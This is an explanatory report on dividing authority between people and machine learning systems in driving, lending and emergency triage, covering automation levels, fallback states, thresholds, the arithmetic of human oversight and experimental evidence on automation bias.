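# Designing safe and secure interaction between people and machine learning systems that take over critical decisions

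## What roles do people keep when a machine takes over a judgement?

Machine learning systems find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies, banks and hospitals now use them to make judgements that trained people used to make, including some that can injure or ruin a person if wrong. People rarely drop out of the work altogether. Someone usually watches the system or takes the cases it cannot handle, and someone is always affected by the result. Designing the interaction means deciding what each of these people can see, who may stop the machine or reverse its decisions, and how much time they have to do so. Much of the vocabulary comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment, which examined these questions in aviation and industrial control long before machine learning arrived.

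Two roles recur throughout. An *overseer* is a person assigned to check, correct or stop a system while it works. A *decision subject* is a person the decision affects. One person can be both, like the driver of a partly automated car.

### Driving, lending and triage

Many times a minute, a driver judges what the things around the car are, what they will do next, and whether to brake, steer or carry on. An automated driving system uses data from cameras, radar or laser sensors to estimate what nearby objects are and what they will do next (for example, that an object ahead is very probably a pedestrian moving left), then outputs steering, braking and acceleration commands. The overseer of a private car sits behind the wheel, while a driverless taxi has nobody there, though the company's staff may give remote assistance, which is advice sent from a distance when the vehicle requests it. Passengers,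 cyclists and pedestrians are decision subjects, although the pedestrians have not agreed to take part.

Loan officers used to judge whether an applicant would repay by reading the application, some payslips and a credit history, and perhaps meeting the applicant. Statistical scorecards took over part of that work decades ago. A machine learning model for lending typically estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and a rule then converts that probability into an approval or a refusal. Risk managers set the rule, loan officers may still handle some applications, and applicants mostly see the outcome.

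A triage nurse in an emergency department looks at each arriving patient, asks what is wrong, measures pulse and blood pressure, and assigns an urgency category that determines who sees a doctor first. A triage tool takes the recorded complaint, the measurements and sometimes the medical history, and outputs an urgency score or a suggested category. The nurse still meets the patient and can notice things that nobody recorded, such as grey skin or a frightened relative.

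In these jobs, the time a person has to step in ranges from seconds in a car to minutes at a triage desk and days at a bank. The jobs also differ in whether people can undo the outcome, since a bank can reverse a refusal a week later but nobody can undo a collision.

### Who has the last word

There are four common ways to divide the authority, and they run from least to most power for the machine.

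Under *advice*, nothing happens until a person acts. The triage tool suggests category 2, and the nurse enters 2 or something else. The nurse formally makes every decision, but the tool can effectively make it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

Under *veto*, the machine's decision takes effect unless a person objects. A bank might release every loan the machine has approved at midnight unless an officer has stopped it. If the officer replaces the machine's decision with another, that is an *override*. The overseer may see the same screen as under advice, but the decision now takes effect if they do nothing, even when they are busy or have not realised that they need to act.

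Under *exceptions*, the machine decides the ordinary cases and passes the others to a person, which is called *deferral*. The loan model approves the clearly good applications, refuses the clearly bad ones and sends the rest to an officer. This reduces the officer's workload, but the officer never sees the cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

Under *appeal*, the machine decides alone, and people review the decision afterwards if the decision subject asks. *Recourse* is the practical means of having a decision explained, corrected or changed. It requires that the decision subject knows a decision was made and that the outcome can still be corrected. A borrower who is refused a loan can ask for a review, but a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can only seek compensation.

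Real systems mix these. A bank can defer its doubtful applications to an officer and also hear appeals on the rest.

Computer scientists have classified the same roles by the order in which person and machine act. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes *human overseeing*, in which the machine predicts and the person then accepts or rejects the prediction. It defines this as a function that takes the case, the machine's prediction and the person's expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". The definition covers both advice and veto because it doesn't specify what happens if the person does nothing. In *learning to abstain*, an extra component assigns each case to either the person or the machine, and only that party makes the prediction. This corresponds to exceptions. The paper also describes *learning together*, in which person and machine repeatedly show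 and correct each other's reasoning until they reach a prediction, an arrangement with no obvious place in an order of authority.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of machine authority grew out of research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control the vehicles' arms and sensors at different degrees of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) set out the ten-level version that later writers usually reproduce. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.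 At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or only when its program calls for it (9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Advice therefore covers levels 2 to 5, and veto is level 6. Exceptions have no level of their own, because the scale describes how a single decision is made, whereas deferral is a rule about which decisions go to the machine and which go to a person. A loan model that decides four in five applications on its own and suggests a decision on the rest works at level 7 or above for most applicants and at level 4 for the others. The scale also has no level for appeal by a borrower or patient who wants to contest the result, because levels 7 to 10 describe what the operator learns.

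Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that a single level of automation per system is too coarse. They split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let each stage have its own level. A triage tool may collect measurements and compute a score with no human help but leave the choice of category to the nurse, so it is highly automated in the early stages and barely automated in the later ones. They started from the view that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is a reason to ask what job the person still has at each stage. Automation can also increase without reducing human control, which a single scale does not capture. Automatic emergency braking, for example, gives the car a new function while the driver goes on driving as before.

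### The SAE driving levels

Carmakers and regulators use a different scale, numbered 0 to 5 and published by SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). The current definitions are in the standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. A one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), describes each level by what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

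At Level 0 the car offers at most warnings and momentary help. A Level 1 feature assists with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature with both, for example by centring the car in its lane while keeping a set distance from the car in front. At all three levels the human is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under limited conditions, and the human must resume driving when alerted, which is called a *takeover*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that alerts the driver when the traffic clears, the motorway is about to end or snow begins to fall. A Level 4 feature, such as a local driverless taxi, also works only under limited conditions but never needs a human to take over for safety. A Level 5 feature would drive everywhere, in all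 conditions.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), Level 2 automation appeared in private cars in the mid-2010s and Level 3 in a few models from 2021. Level 4 operates in limited deployments, such as taxi services in Phoenix, Los Angeles and other US cities. Nobody has deployed Level 5.

The match with the four arrangements is rough but usable.

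| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Ten-level scale | SAE driving levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The case waits | 2 to 5 | Level 0 warnings |
| Veto | The machine's decision stands | 6 | Levels 1 and 2, approximately |
| Exceptions | Ordinary cases go ahead; deferred ones need a backup plan | No single level | Level 3 |
| Appeal | The machine's decision stands | 7 to 10 | Levels 4 and 5, with little left to appeal |

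Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation only roughly fit the veto role, because the driver continuously shares the steering and braking instead of ruling on finished decisions. When a Level 4 taxi sends a request for remote assistance, people partly return to the role of handling exceptions.

An SAE level describes an expected role, which may differ from what a person does. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one street and Level 0 on the next. An earlier summary, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, calls the levels descriptive rather than normative, and technical rather than legal, so the label "Level 3" isn't evidence that a system is good or that its driver will be ready. *Driving Automation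 Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, treats the label as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. SAE makes several distinctions between systems, but these regulations make only one, between features that need a human to fall back on (ADSF-1) and features that do not (ADSF-2). SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to clarify the guidance, says that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they were made for.

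### Operating limits and the fallback state

Those conditions are the system's *operating limits*, called the operational design domain in driving. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, gives the examples of a Level 3 feature limited to heavy traffic on motorways with fully controlled access and a Level 4 feature limited to a mapped city centre. Similarly, a lender might restrict its model to salaried applicants who want to borrow less than 20,000 dollars, and a hospital might restrict its triage tool to adults.

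A system's *fallback state* is the safest condition it can reach without help when it breaks down or reaches its limits. Engineers working on automated driving call this a "minimal risk condition", which a discussion draft of the US House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, first described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but five months later changed this to a stable, stopped condition. The later definition is weaker, and has to be, because a car stopped in a fast lane may well be hit. According to the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, possible end states in the UN guidance work range from stopping in the lane to driving on to the nearest parking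 spot.

What still works determines which of these a car can manage. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates the *attainable* condition, given the limits of the driving system, from the *expected* one, which disregards those limits. Suppose a car loses its view of the road beside a wide, empty shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be all it can attain, while a system without that limit would have reached the shoulder. A standard that accepts the attainable condition therefore requires less of a weaker system.

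The fallback state is easy to supply for a loan, because the application can stay undecided until an officer reads it. It is harder to supply for triage, because a patient whom nobody has ranked is still waiting and may be getting worse. The fallback therefore has to include a nurse who comes to check on the patient.

### Thresholds and errors

Most of these systems output a number, and somebody must choose the *decision threshold*, the value at which that number triggers an action. Say a lender earns 1,000 dollars on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 9,000 on one that defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit is 1,000 × (1 − p) − 9,000 × p, which is above zero only while p is below 0.10. The lender should approve below 10% and refuse above it. The model estimates p, but the 10% threshold depends on what people think each outcome is worth. People keep this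 judgement even when the machine handles every application, and they make it once for thousands of borrowers.

Any threshold lets some errors through. A *false positive* is an alarm without cause, such as a car braking hard for a drifting plastic bag. A *false negative* is a missing alarm, such as the car failing to brake for a child. Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention. A lending model is built to detect defaults, so its false positives are refused applicants who would have repaid.

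*Sensitivity* is the share of real positives that a system flags, and *specificity* is the share of real negatives that it does not flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need urgent care, and a triage tool flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. With a lower threshold, the tool might flag 95 of the urgent patients but also 270 of the others, so sensitivity would rise to 95% and specificity would fall to 70%. For the nurse using the tool, the share of flags that are correct would drop from nearly half (80 of 170) to about a quarter (95 of 365).

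A *calibrated probability* matches how often the predicted event happens. If a lending model is calibrated, about one in ten of the applicants it gives a 10% chance of default will default. The lender's calculation depends on this, because if 20% of them default instead, each loan made at the threshold loses 1,000 dollars on average. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, though, because a model that gives every applicant the average default rate is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between applicants.

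All of these figures describe how a system performs on a particular population. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Punzi and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs, such as when a triage tool built on adult records is used on children, from a change in how common each outcome is. For example, an epidemic could double the number of urgent patients in the example from 100 to 200 per 1,000. Even if sensitivity stayed at 80%, the tool would miss 40 of them instead of 20. A hospital can address the first kind of change with an operating limit, such as "adults only". Operating limits help less in an epidemic, because every patient may fall within them.

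### Safety and security

Engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when that risk is below the level society will tolerate in the given setting. Harm there means injury, or damage to property or the environment, so a wrongful loan refusal counts only if the definition is extended to financial loss. The people involved can raise or lower this risk. A passenger can block a sensor by accident, and an inattentive controller can miss a warning, so some researchers treat person and machine as one team and try to reduce the whole team's risk to a tolerable level.

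*Safety* here concerns harm from error or chance, and *security* concerns harm that someone intends. Fog that hides a stop sign is a safety problem, while a sticker put on the sign to fool the camera is a security problem. A clerk who mistypes an income and an applicant who invents one may put the same wrong number into the model. At a hospital, a loose sensor is a safety problem, and an intruder who edits the patient's record is a security problem.

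The difference matters because frequency, which is half of the definition of risk, means little once somebody is choosing the cases. An input that would fool a car by accident once in ten million miles may be a tolerable risk, but someone who discovers it can put it in front of every passing car.

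## Why is there no principled method for designing the interaction?

An engineer has to estimate a risk before calling it tolerable. This is routine for a pump, because the manufacturer knows roughly how often it fails, and engineers have established methods for calculating how often a plant with two such pumps will lose its cooling. Nobody can do the same calculation for a nurse who checks a triage tool or a driver who supervises a self-driving car. Designers mostly pick an arrangement that seems sensible, or that the law requires, and learn from experience how well it works.

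### What a method would supply

A principled method would start by specifying what the person must notice, how fast they must act and how often they may get it wrong. It would also need a rule for predicting *joint performance*, the quality of the final decisions that person and machine reach together, and a test that could prove the prediction wrong before anyone gets hurt. Finally, it would state a margin of safety, like the spare strength in a lift cable, to cover a tired nurse or an unusual run of patients.

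Safety engineers already work in roughly this way with ordinary equipment. The National Academies describe a process of identifying hazards, then writing safety requirements, and finally testing whether the system meets them. They include "predictable human interaction" among the ingredients of a safe design, so the established method assumes what is hardest to obtain here.

The machine is a weak component too. The best image classifier that the National Academies cite mislabels 3.0% of the pictures in a standard test, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since one figure counts mislabelled pictures and the other counts failures of a whole system, but better training alone will not close a gap that wide. Designers therefore add something outside the model, such as a radar that works when the camera fails, and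 in lending and triage they usually add a person.

### When does a human check help?

For a decision with only two possible answers, such as approve or refuse, simple arithmetic shows whether the person improves matters. Suppose the machine is right with probability a. The person overrides a share r of its right answers, which turns them into errors, and a share w of its wrong answers, which turns them into right ones because there is only one other answer to choose. Joint accuracy is then

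a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The first term counts the right answers that the person left alone, and the second counts the errors that the person corrected. The check helps only if the total exceeds a, the machine's accuracy without any check. Subtracting a from both sides leaves (1 − a)w > ar, and rearranging gives

w/r > a/(1 − a)

The ratio w/r measures how well the person can tell the machine's wrong answers from its right ones. It has to exceed the number of right answers the machine gives for each wrong one.

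Human oversight can lower accuracy even when the person overrides wrong answers far more often than right ones. Suppose a loan model is right 95% of the time, and an officer overrides 3% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. In 10,000 applications, the officer spoils 285 of the model's 9,500 right answers and corrects 150 of its 500 errors. Joint accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.9365, which is worse than the model alone. The officer is 10 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but would have to be more than 19 times as likely to improve on the model, because the model gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

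| Machine's accuracy alone | w/r must exceed | Joint accuracy with this officer | Highest tolerable r if w = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.9030 | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.9365 | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.9633 | 0.3% |

The same officer slightly improves a model that is 90% accurate but makes one that is 99% accurate considerably worse. A more accurate model leaves the officer fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake. At 99% accuracy, even an officer who caught every error would have to leave about 99% of the right answers alone to avoid lowering accuracy.

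The ratios that people achieve in experiments can be far lower than this. For the two-answer task of judging whether someone was lying, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reported 90% accuracy for a model alone and 76% for people guided by it. By the formula, r was at least about 15% in this case. People must have overturned that share of the model's right answers even if they caught none of its errors, and more if they caught some.

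*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured both shares on 122 questions about which a model was unsure. Participants adopted 77.0% of its right suggestions and 61.0% of its wrong ones. If every rejected suggestion counts as an override, r is 0.23 and w is 0.39. The ratio of w to r is then 1.7, which is enough for overrides to help only when the machine is right less than 63% of the time. People might be better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones on easier questions. These questions also had more than two possible answers, and participants who rejected a wrong suggestion chose the right answer only 28.9% of the time. For such tasks, w should count only the overrides that end in the right answer, which makes the condition stricter.

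Making people more suspicious of the AI tends to raise both r and w, and making them more trusting tends to lower both. In fact-checking tests, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some forms of AI assistance helped most when the AI was right and harmed most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. A less suspicious check can be more accurate overall. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breakers rejected its answer in only 47% of cases, against 80% for the people who received advice. The tie-break procedure was still more accurate, because the AI was right 77% of the time across the ten datasets and tie-breakers usually accepted its right answers, whereas people given advice rarely gave up a different opinion they had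 already formed.

### What experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

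The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person reduced accuracy (g = −0.54), and when the person was better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). One experiment in the collection used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine.

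These results come from a particular period and mostly from the advice arrangement, in which the person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Over 95% of the systems worked this way, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one design.

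The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Joint results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because those experiments may have differed in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

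Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis measured how well the AI performed alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, which matters where the law or ethics rules out full automation, but they cannot show whether a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone.

### Why the parts do not predict the whole

A designer cannot reliably predict how well a person and a machine will perform together by measuring each separately. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, even when each party gives perfectly calibrated probabilities and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it will be less accurate than the *worse* of the two in some situations.

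An invented example shows how. A nurse and a triage tool each estimate the chance that a patient needs urgent care. The results for 35 patients are as follows.

| Patients | Tool's estimate | Nurse's estimate | Truly urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 10% | all 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | all 3 |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | none |
| 27 | 10% | 10% | none |

The tool and the nurse are both calibrated. Of the five patients to whom the tool gave a 60% chance of being urgent, three were urgent, and of the thirty to whom it gave 10%, three were urgent. The nurse's record is identical. If each calls a patient urgent above 50%, each gets 30 of the 35 right. Suppose the hospital follows whoever is more confident. An estimate of 10% is further from 50% than an estimate of 60%, so the hospital follows the 10% estimate whenever the two disagree. It then misses all six urgent patients, treats two non-urgent patients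 as urgent, and gets only 27 right. Someone who knew the outcomes for each combination of estimates could get all 35 right by treating a patient as urgent exactly when the tool and the nurse disagree. If the nurse had agreed with the tool every time, both would have the same individual records, but together they would get 30 right.

The hospital therefore needs records of what both parties said about the same patients and how those patients fared. The theorem leaves one exception, which is that a party can safely overrule the other when it is completely certain. For example, a nurse can overrule a tool that ranks an unconscious patient as non-urgent. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure may not hold among the cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and having the other correct only obvious mistakes.

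How much information the person and the system share also matters. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model people who treat an AI recommendation as independent of their own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. A nurse worried by a blood pressure reading may count that reading twice after seeing a high score that the tool derived from it. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, list such differences in information along with differences in goals, experience and reasoning. They complain that researchers seldom say in advance which difference should improve the combination.

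The closest thing to a working prediction rule comes from economics. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the machine's estimate x. From V, they can calculate the accuracy of any design that automates some cases and shows people information about the rest, without a theory of why people behave as they do. They estimated V in an online experiment in which lay people judged whether statements were true, then used it to predict the accuracy of five designs in a second experiment. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

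The method succeeded, but in an easy setting where nobody was in a hurry and a database held the right answers. It also assumes that V stays the same when the design changes. Agarwal and colleagues relied on this assumption to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model they had used, with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They calculated that the best mix of person and machine would be only negligibly better than the machine alone, but they ran no new experiment with people. A nurse who has worked for a year with a tool that is hardly ever wrong may respond to "90%" differently from a first-time participant.

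### People adapt to the machine

Unlike a pump, a person may work less hard when the machine beside them improves. Participants in the fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the machine's estimate was confident, although the effect was small in that setting. In the specification of the human part, r and w therefore describe a person working with a particular machine, and a new version of the machine can change both.

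Suppose the loan officer becomes less vigilant as the 95% model proves reliable, and now overrides 1% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy rises from 93.65% to 94.55% because the officer overturns fewer right answers, even though nine in ten of the model's errors now get through. A bank that tracks only joint accuracy would see an improvement, but it has become less safe if the errors that get through include the most harmful ones.

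### Rare failures and missing feedback

Testing the overseer gets harder as the model makes fewer errors. A model that is right 99% of the time makes about ten errors in 1,000 cases. If the overseer catches three of the ten, the true share of errors they catch, w, could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, even after the bank or hospital has paid for 1,000 reviews. Rare errors are also harder to catch, because people are poor at staying alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

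Counting catches also requires knowing which answers were right. A driver finds out within seconds whether braking was necessary, but a triage nurse hands the patient on and may never hear the diagnosis. When a bank officer turns an approval into a refusal, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Without this feedback, the organisation cannot measure r and w, and the overseer cannot learn when to trust the machine.

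### Conflicting goals

The arithmetic so far has treated all errors as equally bad. In the worked example, the officer corrected 150 wrong answers but changed 285 right ones to wrong, so the check is worth having if correcting an error matters more than 1.9 times as much as introducing one. It could easily matter that much in an emergency department, where missing a heart attack can kill, while moving a patient up the queue unnecessarily makes others wait. Nobody can state a margin of safety for the arrangement until someone has decided how much each kind of error matters, and the hospital, the patient and the patients behind them in the queue may disagree.

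The person may also be pursuing a different goal from the one the model was trained for. Rastogi and colleagues point out that bankers care about keeping a client relationship as well as about the risk of default. An officer who approves a loan against the model's advice might be misjudging the risk or making a decision that the bank wants, and an accuracy score doesn't show which. Employers who reward speed add to the problem, because the quickest way to get through cases is to accept the model's recommendations.

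### The missing discipline

The National Academies concluded that putting machine learning into physical systems safely "requires a new engineering discipline" that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. An ordinary component has a written description of what it must do, but the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. Engineers can test the component on further examples, but they cannot check before deployment that the examples vary in every way that will matter later. Another obstacle is that machine learning researchers mostly try to improve a component's average score on a fixed test, while safety engineers want to know how the whole system fails.

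The National Academies distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which tests the model, from application-centric evaluation, which tests the complete system where people will use it. They describe the second as "largely a green field" and call for methods that test the system throughout its life, under expected, slightly abnormal and surprising conditions. They also want designers to identify how a user's understanding of the situation can differ from reality, and to design the interaction around those differences. Their review reflects knowledge at the end of 2024 and does not cover lending. Lenders have the same difficulty testing a model and a loan officer together.

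*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), a more recent attempt to fill the gap, came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. It sets out three increasingly demanding goals. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, as a driver does in a partly automated car. *Error detection* means recognising bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. *Synergy* means intervening on the wrong outputs and trusting the right ones well enough that the person and the system together outperform either alone.

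Distinguishing the goals is useful because they require different evidence. Error detection requires a high w, which an overseer can reach by overriding almost everything. Synergy requires a high w/r, which that overseer would not reach. A hospital that wants a nurse to catch a tool's mistakes should therefore decide whether it also expects the nurse to leave the tool's correct answers alone.

Gaube and colleagues add a template for recording who monitors what, which signals they receive, when they should act and what authority they have. It covers overseers of single decisions, developers who watch for trends, and compliance officers. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template specifies much of the human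 part, but it contains no rule for predicting joint performance and no numerical margin. Gaube and colleagues list testing oversight among the open problems.

### Does aviation already have the method?

Human factors engineers could fairly reply that a principled method exists and that computer scientists have neglected it. Airlines analyse what each crew member has to do, train crews in simulators, rehearse emergencies and investigate incidents. The US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the US car regulator more often gets involved near the end. The *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) from SERC, a systems engineering research centre, likewise treats integrating people into the design as part of building and testing AI systems. The National Academies count established safety-critical systems among the most dependable ever built,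 which supports the engineers' case.

Much of this carries over. A triage nurse, like a pilot, needs a manageable workload, a clear alarm and the authority to act. The older field's warnings also apply. Gaube and colleagues cite decades of its research on how people lose vigilance during passive monitoring and lose skills they no longer practise, and they accept that many of their own questions are not new.

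Simulator training transfers less well to machine learning systems. Instructors can have pilots rehearse a blocked airspeed sensor because engineers know how such sensors fail and what the cockpit instruments will show. Engineers have no comparable list of failures for a learned model, and its wrong answers can look exactly like right ones and carry the same high confidence. Training also relies on the equipment staying the same. Safety regulators in most fields require new tests when a manufacturer changes a system, but a developer may want to retrain a model often, and each new version can make mistakes that its overseers have not learned to expect.

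Systems also differ in how much their safety depends on the person. AI tools for medical imaging commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies regard this as generally inconsistent with safety-critical practice, in which the developer shows before deployment that a system complies without human intervention. If a model is wrong three times in a hundred and a person is expected to correct the errors, its safety depends on that person far more than the safety of a system that complies on its own.

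Even within its own field, human factors engineering identifies risks better than it predicts performance. Its ten-level scale of automation describes how tasks are divided between person and machine, and its research gives good reasons to expect an idle supervisor to miss things, but neither can predict how accurate a particular nurse and a particular tool will be together. The method carries over best to a learned system with a narrow task, tight operating limits, infrequent updates and failures that a person can see. Automatic emergency braking fits this description fairly well, but it fits much less well for a triage tool that its developer retrains every few months and whose errors are discovered only after the patient has left the department.

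## Can people catch the machine's errors, and does changing what they see help?

People catch some of a machine's errors, but in many experiments they let a large share through, even when they are experts who could have answered correctly on their own. Designers have tried to help by changing what people see and when they see it. Most of these changes affect how often people agree with the machine, but few make them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

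### Why people miss errors

Automation bias can lead an overseer to accept a false alarm or to overlook something because no alarm went off. Overlooked cases are harder to guard against because the screen shows nothing to question. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases less often and for less time when using the AI. They had partly stopped searching, rather than noticing a suspicious patch and then dismissing it because of the AI. The researchers deliberately included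 many cases that the AI got wrong, so the figures don't show how often this happens in a clinic.

Another mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. A nurse who reads "probable muscle strain" before meeting a patient may ask about heavy lifting but not about breathlessness. The first answer can also come from a person. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

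People also become less vigilant when errors are rare, because nearly every check turns out to be unnecessary. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on areas where they thought the AI was weak, or on borderline grades. Earlier work that Faas and colleagues draw on holds that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job well. A better screen mostly helps by giving overseers the knowledge to recognise errors.

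Finally, people who disagree with a machine may conclude that they are wrong. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), a study of radiology residents, some residents kept their rating of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output but changed their confidence in that rating, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Doubting yourself is reasonable if the machine is more accurate than you, but it removes the human safeguard when the machine starts to fail.

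### Rejecting good advice

People also overrule machines that are right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants got 37.0% of a set of hard questions right on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by copying its answers.

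One cause is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when its forecasts are still better than one's own. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* summarises research on this aversion and notes that giving people even slight control over an imperfect algorithm reduces it. It also cites experiments in which people, especially non-experts, gave algorithmic advice a lot of weight. Which tendency is stronger depends on the task, the person and what they have seen the machine do.

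A warning that makes everyone more sceptical tends to make people override the machine more often both when it is wrong and when it is right. An experiment on a remedy therefore has to report the results for these two cases separately.

### The mammography experiment of 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

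| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The result became a standard warning against assuming that experts will catch a machine's errors. It is weaker as a measurement because the AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a much higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also did not read the images without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images they would have rated correctly unaided.

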